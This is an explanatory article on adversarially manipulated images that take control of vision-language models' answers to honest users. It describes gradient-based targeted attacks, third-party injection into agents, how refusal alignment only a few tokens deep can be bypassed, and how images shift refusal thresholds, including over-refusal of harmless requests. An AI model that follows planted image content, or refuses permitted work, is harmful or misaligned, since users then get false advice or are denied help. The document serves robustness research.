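# Does safety training protect honest users of multimodal AI models from manipulated images?

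## How vision-language models read images and are trained to refuse

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, extract the contents of scanned documents and ask about pictures. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, altered the pixels of ordinary photographs so that a user who asked an open model for a caption would get the answer "Please reset your password". The changes were so small that a person would be unlikely to notice them.

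Developers train vision-language models to refuse harmful requests and to withhold toxic text. Does that training also protect an honest user, who makes an innocent request, when a third party has altered the image to control the answer?

### From pixels to words

A language model processes vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. To make the model handle pictures, developers have to turn them into vectors of the same kind.

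The easiest design to follow is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). They took an existing language model, Vicuna, and an existing vision encoder, CLIP. A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a grid of vectors, and CLIP is the best-known one. Its vectors do not have the right length for Vicuna, so Liu and colleagues put a trainable matrix W between the two parts:

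H = W · Z, with Z = g(X)

Here X is the image, g is the encoder, Z is the encoder's output and H is a sequence of vectors, each the same length as a word embedding. The language model then processes H as if it were text placed before or after the user's question. Because the image and the question arrive as vectors in one sequence, nothing in this arrangement marks the question as the instruction and the image as only material to be interpreted.

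The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the chosen token joins the input for the next step. The probability of a whole answer y, given an input x that includes the image, is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

with one factor for each token up to the last. Take "Please reset your password" as four tokens. For a photograph of horses in a field the first factor is tiny, since captions of horses do not begin with "Please". The last factor is large even without any tampering, because "password" is a natural continuation of "Please reset your". If an attacker could raise all four factors to 0.9, the sentence as a whole would have a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Most of the work lies at the start of the sentence. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues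 (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, relied on the same property when they attacked models to get toxic text: once a reply had begun with something harmful, it went on in that vein with no further manipulation.

Other models connect the image encoder to the language model differently. The survey *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists three common methods. The first is the projection that LLaVA uses. The second uses a small module with learnable queries to extract a set of vectors from the encoder's output. The third adds cross-attention layers inside the language model, through which the text vectors draw on the image vectors. OpenFlamingo, the model in the password case, uses this third method. The product formula is the same for all three.

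Current models keep the same general design. Qwen3-VL combines a vision encoder (SigLIP-2), a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one, and a language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Chen, Ni and colleagues note in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) that most modern models still have a pretrained encoder, but they predict from scaling experiments that models without one will catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly a thousandth of what recent flagship models use. Google DeepMind has already released a model without one, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that uses a single matrix multiplication to map raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model's input space (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). In all these designs, with or without an encoder, a small change to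 a pixel produces a calculable change in the probability of each word.

Developers differ in which parts of the model they train, which affects what safety training can change. Liu and colleagues kept LLaVA's encoder frozen throughout training. They first trained the matrix W alone on 595,000 images with captions, then W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. Google DeepMind also kept its vision encoders frozen during Gemma 4's pretraining, while Qwen Team trained the encoder along with everything else after a short warm-up. If the encoder stays frozen during safety training, an altered image produces the same vectors afterward as it did before, so any protection has to come from later parts of the model.

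### Safety training in outline

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text the way internet text tends to continue, which can include insults. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. It is usually based on a more general method for getting models to follow instructions, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers (about 13,000 training prompts). The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. When the prompt asked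 for respectful language, the resulting model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this recipe to harmlessness. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), the crowdworkers who supplied the ratings tried to write prompts that would draw out harmful replies, saw two replies from the model, and marked the less harmful one. *Constitutional AI* replaces these human judgements of harm with an AI model's, which are cheaper.

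Refusal training is the part of all this that makes a model decline harmful requests. In its classic form, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, it treats each request as either safe, in which case the model should comply fully, or unsafe, in which case it should refuse. The demonstrations include refusals, and the ratings favour them where they are due. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, found this brittle: a model could refuse a question about igniting fireworks powder at a distance and answer the same question when the user phrased it as an engineering exercise. For GPT-5 they changed the reward to

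r = h · s

where h scores how helpful the answer is and s how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A very useful answer with h = 0.9 earns nothing if s = 0, and a bare refusal with s = 1 earns little if h is low. The reward thus falls on what the model puts out, more than on how the request sounds. For an honest user with a tampered image that looks like a promising shift, since the request in such a case is harmless and only the output is bad. But the scores still come from the prompts that the developers chose to train on, and from a policy that lists particular kinds of harm.

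Researchers now apply the same two steps, supervised fine-tuning and then optimisation on preference data, to requests that combine an image with text. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) trained three open models this way, including Qwen2-VL-7B. It measured the share of replies that a judge model rated harmless and checked that the models still responded properly to safe questions about sensitive pictures. Training of this kind appears to work well on ordinary images. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 with its safety filters switched off and reported minimal policy violations for image inputs at every model size.

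### What an attacker changes, and how

A manipulated image, or adversarial image, is one whose pixels someone has changed by optimisation to alter the model's output. To keep the change inconspicuous, the attacker limits how far any pixel value can move. This limit is called the perturbation size, ε. Digital images usually store each value as one of 256 brightness levels, so one step on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1/255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that such images discard all detail finer than one step. At ε = 1/255, the attacker can change each value by at most one step.

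An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Even if each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^150,528 possible images, ignoring values already at the end of the scale. That number has more than 71,000 digits, and practically all of these images look like the same photograph to a human viewer.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also gives a reason why many tiny changes can have a large effect together. A unit in a network can multiply each input value by a weight and add up the products. If the weights have a typical size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, moving one input by 1/255 shifts the sum by about 0.00004. If an attacker moves each of the 150,528 inputs in whichever direction raises the sum, the total shift is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength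 would mostly cancel out, typically changing the sum by about 0.015. This is why a model can read a grainy photograph correctly and still be misled by a change that nobody can see.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out a weakness in this argument. When an image has more pixels, the ordinary signal from the picture also adds up over more inputs, so the ratio between the tampering and the signal stays the same. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier was about as easy to fool on enlarged images as on small ones. The number of pixels therefore cannot be the whole explanation. How easily a model is fooled must also depend on which patterns its weights respond to, which training can in principle change.

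To find the right combination among so many, attackers use the gradient. The standard method is projected gradient descent, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual account of it. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the attacker wants. One backward pass through the network then gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The attacker moves all the values slightly in those directions, brings any that are now more than ε from the original back within that limit (the "projection"), and repeats. Developers use the same calculation to train a network, but they adjust the weights, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The starting point makes little difference to the loss the search reaches, at least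 for the small image classifiers studied in the paper, where searches from 100,000 random points around the same image ended at very similar values.

Untargeted and targeted attacks use different losses. An untargeted attack makes the correct answer improbable, whatever wrong answer results. A targeted attack aims for a particular output, so its loss is the negative logarithm of p(y | x), with the attacker's chosen sentence as y. Targeted attacks take much more effort. Schlarmann and Hein ran both on 100 photographs at ε = 1/255. The untargeted attack lowered a standard caption-quality score from 74 after one step to 39 after ten. The targeted attack did not produce the chosen sentence for any image in ten steps, but it did for 12% of the images after 100 steps, 56% after 500, and 83% after 5,000.

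All this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients through the model, which requires a copy of its weights. Researchers call this a white-box attack, and anyone who downloads an open model can carry one out. If the model runs only on a company's servers, the attacker can build the image on a different model and hope that it also works on the intended one, which is called transfer. Shared components give some reason to expect transfer. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for instance, both contain the same type of CLIP encoder. The survey by Liu and colleagues mentions an intermediate case, an attack that needs only the vision encoder's weights and treats the language model as a black box.

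### Why images are easier to attack than text

An attacker could try to do the same with text by adding an odd string to the prompt, but the gradient is much less helpful there. The attacker can change a pixel value slightly in whichever direction the gradient indicates, but can only replace a token with another token. Gemma 4's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, and there may be none close to the current one in the right direction. Images can also give the model inputs that text cannot, because the vectors produced from an image don't have to match the embedding of any token.

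Pixels are also discrete. An image file stores brightness in whole steps, so an attacker who wants to put the picture on a website has to round the result. At ε = 1/255, rounding leaves only three possible values for each pixel, which may weaken the attack. However, the attacker can still search among fractional values first and round at the end, whereas text has no intermediate values to search.

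Carlini and colleagues found that the text searches of 2023 performed poorly. They tried two on Vicuna, a model fine-tuned against toxic output, allowing each to alter up to 30 tokens in a conversation. Neither produced toxic words in more than 8% of cases. To check whether the fine-tuning had made the model robust, they tested the same searches on GPT-2, an older and weaker model, using tasks for which they had already found a working string by brute force. The better search solved 11% of these tasks, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because the searches missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure against a model cannot show that it is safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger search would succeed against text-only models too.

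## The honest user and the third party who supplies the image

The gradient search works the same way whoever runs it. A user can run it to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give, and a stranger can run it to control what the model tells somebody else. Most early experiments studied users who attack the model. Whether their results apply to honest users depends on how similar the two situations are.

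### The honest-user case

In the honest-user case, a user makes a request that would be harmless if the image were what it appears to be. Without the user's knowledge, a third party, someone other than the user and the developer, has changed the pixels by optimisation to control the model's answer. That answer harms the user or someone else who relies on it. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) gives a typical example in which an attacker posts a manipulated photograph of a striking landmark, and a user downloads it and asks a model where the place is.

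In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by who carries them out. The primary user carries out a direct attack, whereas in an indirect attack a third party plants material that the model will process, and the primary user is often the victim. Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe a malicious user, who has no need for stealth, and a malicious third party, who feeds data to an honest user's assistant, for instance to steal the user's emails. About the third-party case they say only that "there might be stricter constraints on a valid attack". They imposed no such constraints in their own experiments, although they thought the attacks likely to be practical in both settings. The survey by Liu and colleagues attributes ten of the 14 attacks it lists to users, three to third parties, and one to either.

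A model can also mislead an honest user when nobody has manipulated the image. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, note that engineers traditionally separate safety from security by intention, so that safety covers accidents and security covers attacks. They find the line blurred for AI models, because attackers exploit the same weaknesses that cause accidents. The user is misled either way, but the intention matters a great deal for measuring the risk. If a model misidentifies one medicine in a thousand in ordinary photographs, a user who asks about one box has a 0.1% chance of getting a wrong answer. But an attacker doesn't pick photographs at random. As Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attackers can try out candidate images on a private account and post one that works. A low error rate on ordinary images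 therefore doesn't limit the error rate on manipulated ones. To check whether manipulation caused a particular error, one can ask the model the same question about the original image. If the answer is just as wrong, the manipulation did not cause it.

### Three constraints on the third party

A jailbreaker chooses the image, writes the question and reads the answer, whereas a third party controls only the image. Because the user would object to the result, the third party has to change the image without the user noticing and make the model give an answer the user will believe. The attack also has to work without the third party knowing the user's question.

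Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and set practically no limit on the perturbation size ε. Few people would ask a model about an image that looks like coloured static. Schlarmann and Hein, who raised the question of honest users in their 2023 paper, therefore limited ε to 1/255 or 4/255, while jailbreak studies at the time used 16/255 or more. A tighter limit makes the attack harder. With 500 steps of optimisation, the sentence "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" appeared in 4% of captions at 1/255 and in 84% at 4/255.

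Still, ε only approximates what people notice. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* defines the requirement in terms of an observer, who must be unable to tell the exchange from a reference the attacker chooses, usually an ordinary conversation about an ordinary picture. Most of its images use an ε of 8/255, but photographs of packaging with printed text needed 32/255. The paper concedes that attentive users could spot traces at high resolution, but argues that an attacker who reaches many people can succeed without fooling all of them. That argument seems right for a picture in a social media feed but is less persuasive for an attack on one careful person.

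Believability is easiest to define with the two conditions in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. Let p be the user's question, x the original image and y the model's answer to the manipulated one. Then

α(y, z) = 1 if the answer serves the attacker's purpose z

β(p, x, y) = 1 if the answer is an appropriate reply to p about x

and the attack succeeds only if both equal 1. A jailbreaker needs only α. When the researchers tested images built with an earlier jailbreak method, a judge model found none of the resulting answers relevant to the question and the picture. Relevance is also all that the judge checked. "Yes, you can take this" is a fitting reply to a question about a pill, true or not.

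β is too strict as a general definition of harm to honest users. "Please reset your password" is not a plausible caption for a picture of a field of horses, but a user might still think the message came from the service. And a child who asks about a cartoon and gets a stream of abuse is harmed without believing any of it. An answer has to be believable only when the harm depends on the user believing it, as in fraud, false news and bad advice.

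The unknown question changes the optimisation itself. A jailbreaker can raise the probability of one answer to one question. A third party has to prepare for a set Q of likely questions, and so searches for the image x′ that maximises

Σ log p(y_q | q, x′), summed over all q in Q, with no pixel value more than ε from the original

where y_q is the answer the attacker wants for question q. The simplest choice is to make y_q the same for every question. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) pursues this: one image that draws the same response whatever the user asks. The trouble is that a sentence that suits one question is absurd as a reply to most others, so an attacker who solves the problem of the unknown question in this way makes the answer harder to believe.

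Researchers have found several ways around the conflict. For *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each picture and answer each one with the desired slant. They used 40% of the pairs to build the image and the rest to test it. The answers then vary with the question and share only the slant. Schlarmann and Hein's landmark attack of 2026 leaves most answers alone and waits for a topic. It maximises the sum

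log p(y₁ | t₁, x′) + log p(y₂ | c, t₂, x′)

t₁ is an ordinary opening question and y₁ is its normal answer. t₂ is a question on the chosen topic, such as which stock to buy, and y₂ is the attacker's sentence. c is the conversation in between, and the search varies its length so that the image will work whether the topic comes up early or late. The first term keeps the model's behaviour normal until the topic comes up.

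*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* instead describes an attack that moves the encoder's output for one picture toward its output for a different one, so that the model answers any question sensibly, but about the wrong thing. The attack needs no list of questions, but it restricts what the attacker can achieve. To show this, the paper considers a hypothetical attacker with complete control over which picture the model receives. If a user asks a chatbot with access to the news who died today, no picture will make it name a living billionaire. An attacker who can also write the question can do more. If they ask "who is it?" under a headline about a billionaire's death, a model that has received only the billionaire's portrait will give the name.

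Attackers can find it hard to meet all the constraints at once. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) assumed a user with a harmless question and an attacker who controls only the pixels, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and manipulated images at ε = 16/255. The manipulation changed the answer in 66% of pairs. The answer contained some trace of the attacker's content in only 50 pairs, or 0.8%, and in two of those it contained the chosen phrase more or less word for word. Part of this gap arose because Liu and Lao hid the attack in an ordinary photograph by passing it through a second network, which by their own account partly erased the message. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks that optimise the photograph directly, but it is a good reason to distrust any success rate that counts every changed answer.

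### Which jailbreak findings carry over

A third party has fewer usable images than a jailbreaker but more possible goals, so neither kind of attack is simply an easier version of the other. The third party needs an image that looks close to an ordinary photograph, while a jailbreaker can also use images that look like noise. But a jailbreaker wants text that the developer's rules forbid, and a third party may be content with a wrong name or a recommendation for a cheap watch.

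If pixels alone can make a safety-trained model open its reply with abuse, they can do so whoever supplies the image, so evidence of this mechanism also applies to honest users. Carlini and colleagues mostly paired their images with ordinary opening questions from a public collection of conversations, which are close to what an honest user would type. They also measured how much the pixels had changed and found the changes small. But they started from noise, so only tests on photographs can show that an unnoticeable change is enough. Their examples with a request for a vile letter or for advice on getting away with murder do not apply to honest users, because the user in those examples asked for harm.

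Failed jailbreaks also don't show that honest users are safe. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, jailbreak images transfer unreliably between models, but images that make a model misidentify what they show transfer consistently because different encoders share low-level features. A model could therefore resist every known jailbreak image and still misidentify a medicine. A filter that detects harmful requests may stop many jailbreaks, but it has nothing to detect when an honest user asks about a manipulated image.

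### Hard cases

Some blind people rely on a model to describe images. Much of this use falls outside the definition, because people photograph their own post or groceries and no third party alters the image. The definition does cover pictures from a shop's website or a message, and an attacker then doesn't have to make the change too subtle to see. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people about how they check AI descriptions. They test the software on familiar things, use touch and other senses, ask sighted people, and compare several apps. Comparing apps is a good way to catch accidental errors, but it may work less well against an attack, since *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses an open encoder to build images that should mislead any system containing that encoder. Even accidental errors are hard to catch.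 *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision participants identified only half of the mistakes a food recogniser made.

A user who forwards a meme can be an honest user or merely a carrier. If Ana receives a manipulated meme, finds it funny and sends it to Ben, who asks a model to explain it, then Ben is the honest user and the third party is whoever altered the meme. Ana is a carrier who supplied the image but did not attack anyone. If Ana knows about the manipulation and asks a public chatbot about the meme so that others will read a false answer, she is an attacker, and this is no longer an honest-user case even though the readers are innocent. Whether a case counts depends on who altered the image, who knew and why it was altered. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, alter photographs to protect the privacy of people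 in them, so that models decline intrusive questions and still answer legitimate ones. An honest user may get an undeserved refusal for such an image, but this is a side effect of the protection, and nobody set out to deceive.

A user who asks an innocent but sensitive medical question fits the definition of an honest user, but safety training may still affect the answer. "Can I take this while pregnant?" is harmless, yet it mentions drugs and a health risk, so a model might respond with caution or refuse. This can happen without an attacker. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer a harmless request in text alone but refuse it once the user attaches a blank canvas or an unrelated photograph. When a third party has manipulated the image, caution helps only if it keeps the model from giving a verdict. Suppose the photograph shows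 an acne drug that causes birth defects, but the manipulation makes the encoder's output resemble that for a prenatal vitamin. "Yes, this is safe" would be a correct answer about the vitamin, so a general rule against dangerous advice would not block it.

An agent that opens a web page unasked is the hardest case for the definition. An agent is software in which a model acts on the user's behalf, for instance by comparing products, and the user may never see the images it processes. The definition should therefore cover any image that reaches the model while it works on the user's task. This loosens the constraints on the attacker. When nobody is looking at the image, the change needs to escape notice only if someone inspects the image later, and the output needs to be an action the software will carry out, whether or not a person would find it believable. The attacker still does not know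 the exact request, but can guess what an agent on a shopping page is likely to be doing. Liu and Lao mention poisoned banners in screenshots as one such risk, and their few successful injections were mostly on images of screens and documents.

### The argument in six premises

The case that safety training leaves honest users unprotected can now be put as six premises. A leading objection follows each one.

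1. Refusal training acts on requests and text that look harmful, on inputs like those in the training data. Newer methods, such as the one Yuan and colleagues describe, mainly score the answer.
2. The honest user's request is innocent. Innocent requests can sound harmful, and safety training may then act after all.
3. A slightly changed image can decide what a safety-trained model says. Disturbing an answer is much easier than dictating one, as Liu and Lao found.
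4. Much harmful text is not of a kind that models learn to withhold. A wrong answer without harmful content is a failure of robustness, as the survey by Liu and colleagues classes it, and safety training never promised to prevent it.
5. All this holds for the models people use. Many experiments attacked small open models whose weights the attacker had.
6. Current safety training does not close the hole. Developers can add manipulated images to the training, and some may have done so without announcing it.

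It follows that safety training, as developers now practise it, does not protect honest users from manipulated images.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that nothing in the user's request would trigger a refusal. They do not show that the model will produce abuse, because training also makes abusive text less likely, whatever the user asks. For toxic output, the conclusion therefore depends on whether premise 3 holds for text that the model has learned to avoid. Training does not suppress false answers about a medicine or a stock in this way, so for those the conclusion rests almost entirely on premises 3 and 4.

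The objection to premise 1 is therefore weaker than it first appears. Scoring answers could make toxic output rarer, but to catch a false answer, the scoring model would also need information about what the original picture showed. The objection to premise 4 is partly about terminology. A developer may fairly say that factual errors fall outside the scope of safety training, but safety training still didn't protect the user who took the wrong pill.

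Premise 6 describes current practice, so the argument cannot show that safety training must fail. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* goes further and calls safety fine-tuning and refusal training irrelevant to its attacks, because the model answers honestly about what it has misidentified. This is right for training that only teaches a model what to refuse, but fine-tuning that also updates the vision encoder on manipulated images with correct answers could change the misidentification itself. Carlini and colleagues claim more narrowly that alignment techniques are unlikely to succeed if they do not account for optimised inputs.

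## What refusal training covers, and whether it carries over to images

Premise 1 is that refusal training acts on requests and text that look harmful and resemble the training data. If so, a model's good record on harmful requests is poor evidence of how it handles manipulated images. However, even an ordinary, unaltered photograph may change how readily a model refuses.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

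Safety training by example answers lowers an average. The developer has n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a desired answer yᵢ, and adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

(1/n) · Σ −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Training on preference ratings uses a different formula, but it also averages over a set of prompts. Robust training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, minimises

(1/n) · Σ max −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ + δ)

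where the maximum runs over all changes δ that move no pixel value by more than ε. This inner maximum is itself an attack. For every example, the developer has to find the worst image in a small region around the original and then train the model to answer that one correctly.

Since δ = 0 is an allowed change, the worst loss in a region is never lower than the loss at its centre. So a model that does well on the second objective also does well on the first, but the converse need not hold. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels at ε = 1/255, the region contains about 10^71,820 images. If only one in 10^1,000 of them made the model produce abuse, no training set or test on random variations of the photograph would ever include one, and the measured average would be the same whether or not such images existed. There would still be 10^70,820 of them for an attacker to find by following the gradient.

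This argument concerns only what the training objectives guarantee. A model could still be robust if its answers happened to change slowly with the pixels, and ordinary safety training may help a little. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) reports that white-box attacks still made its safety-trained models more harmful, though less harmful than the originals. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes adding random noise to the training images, which lowers the average loss over the region around each image but doesn't guarantee a low loss at the worst point in that region.

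### Refusing and withholding

A model can learn two different things from safety training. Let r be a refusal and h a harmful text.

- Refusing: p(r | x) is high whenever x is a harmful request.
- Withholding: p(h | x) is low for every x, whatever the user asked.

A user who asks for abuse cannot tell whether a model has learned to decline harmful requests or to withhold abusive output, because either way it produces no abuse. The difference appears when the request is innocent. There is then no harmful request to decline, so only withholding abusive output could help an honest user.

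Most safety tests send harmful requests and count refusals, so they cannot show whether a model has learned to withhold help with the harm itself or something narrower. To separate the two, Gatys and Palaskar (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differ only in the form of the output. One request in each pair asks for an answer in words, and the other asks for a point or a box on the picture, which a robot or other software could act on. Averaged over five models, refusals were 31 to 59 percentage points rarer for points and boxes, depending on the kind of harm, and a safety instruction in the system prompt did not close the gap. If the models had learned to withhold help with the harm itself, the form of the output should have mattered much less. Fine-tuning raised refusals of these requests by 64 to 85 points in two models,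 even for a kind of harm that the fine-tuning had not covered, so the models could learn to refuse more broadly, but their developers had not trained them to.

### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, show with an extreme case how a model can refuse perfectly without learning to withhold anything. Split a harmful answer h into its first token h₁ and the rest. Suppose training has reduced the probability of the first token to zero and left everything after it untouched:

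p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(rest | x, h₁) = 0 · 1 = 0

This model never gives the harmful answer on its own, so it passes any test that consists of sending requests and checking the replies. But if something else supplies the first token of that answer, the model always produces the rest.

Real models resemble this one but are less extreme. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, instructions for a burglary rarely follow a refusal, so the model had already learned how to continue a refusal in pretraining, and safety training only needs to teach it to start one.

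To see whether it adds more than that, the researchers compared the two versions of the model on harmful answers. At each token, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterward. In a more direct test, they began the model's reply with the start of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers without this opening, but it continued harmfully in 42% of cases after five such tokens and in 57% after 40.

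They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers don't write a harmful opening followed by a refusal, because people don't normally talk that way. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on replies the model itself produces. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized there.

The attacker's main task was already to make the first few tokens of an abusive response more likely, and safety training now appears to concentrate its resistance on those same tokens. An image that gets the model past them would meet little further resistance, which is bad for honest users. However, all the requests in these tests were harmful. The figures may overstate how readily a model would continue an abusive opening for an honest user, because such an opening fits a request for abuse better than a request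 for a caption.

Developers can also train a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples, half the time inserting up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. Afterward, the model continued a five-token harmful opening in only 2.8% of cases and a 40-token one in 4.5%. Its usefulness fell slightly. In comparisons judged by another model, its answers beat those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from preference training in stages, which suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary preference training did.

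This is a step from refusing toward withholding, since the model now resists continuing harmful text that it has already begun, but the step may not be large enough. All 256 examples start from a harmful instruction, and Qi and colleagues mixed them with harmless instructions that the model was trained to answer exactly as before. A model trained this way might learn to stop a harmful answer only when the request was harmful too. A more general remedy may be possible. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a language model's internal state separates harmful from harmless answers more and more clearly as the answer gets longer, but that the signal is easy to read only after inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Models seem to detect that their own text is harmful without this being enough to stop them.

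### What happens to refusal when developers add vision

All of this concerns text. The language model inside a vision-language model has usually already had safety training. Fine-tuning it on images changes its weights and undoes some of the effect of that training, before any user attaches an image.

Zong and colleagues measured the loss by sending the same text to models before and after they were trained to handle images. Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions in one test, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it, answered 26.5%. They also found harmful material in LLaVA's training data, including 247 examples that a safety classifier flagged. Retraining without these lowered the figure only to 22.5%. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered both the text and the images before training and still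 saw the rate of harmful replies to text rise from 10.4% to 54.4%. The model's refusals of harmless questions fell at the same time, from 68% to 19.6%. It had become more compliant in general, which is less alarming than if it had become more compliant only with harmful requests, but still leaves the user with a weaker safeguard.

The image itself also affects how safely a model replies. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used 1,110 harmful requests that a model can answer without seeing a picture, each paired with a harmless photograph. They varied only what accompanied the request. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge model rated unsafe.

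| Model | Photograph | Blank image | Photograph with random noise | Caption in place of photograph | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

For the smaller LLaVA, the photograph adds about 60 points, but a blank image adds 55, so the picture's content explains very little. Liu and colleagues suggest that an image moves the model's internal vectors away from the region where the language model learned to refuse. They tested this by estimating the shift and removing it while the model ran. Their estimate was the difference between the vectors for a request alone and for the same request with a meaningless image. With no new training, removing the shift cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe replies to the requests with photographs from 61.5% to 3.2%, so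 the model still had the ability to refuse, but the image had kept it from taking effect.

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) reached a similar view of newer models. They used text alone to compute a refusal direction, which is the average internal vector for requests the model refuses minus the average for those it accepts. Pushing the model further along this direction made it refuse to describe unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so something learned from text carries over to images. But the vectors for both safe and unsafe pictures already pointed toward refusal, and at one layer of Gemma 3 the same push made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe ones. Subtracting the average vector for plain coloured images separated the two kinds much better.

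### Ten models stricter, seven looser

Testing only harmful requests can't show why an image makes a model refuse less often. The model may have become worse at recognising harm, or it may refuse less of everything. The blank-image study, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, separates these possibilities by attaching a white canvas to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, such as a question about inventing an online persona for a prank. None of the requests mentions a picture. The study tested 17 open models, five of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 22 settings.

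They took their measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

d′ measures how well the refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and c is the threshold for refusing. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds of request. With text alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, which gives c = −½ · (1.29 − 0.25) = −0.52. With the empty canvas added, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, so c = −½ · (1.85 + 0.65) = −1.25. The canvas made the model much more cautious, lowering c by 0.73. The model also separated harmful from harmless requests slightly less well, as d′ fell from about 1.5 to 1.2.

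The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. In all 14 settings where refusal rates changed clearly for both sets of requests, they moved in the same direction.

Everyday photographs had much the same effect as the canvas. Across the settings, the shift from a single photograph and the shift from the canvas had a correlation of 0.97. Extra length does not explain the shift in most cases. The researchers tried neutral text with as many tokens as the image in 15 clear cases, and it failed to reproduce the shift in 11. In the other four, they could not separate the effect of the image from that of the added length.

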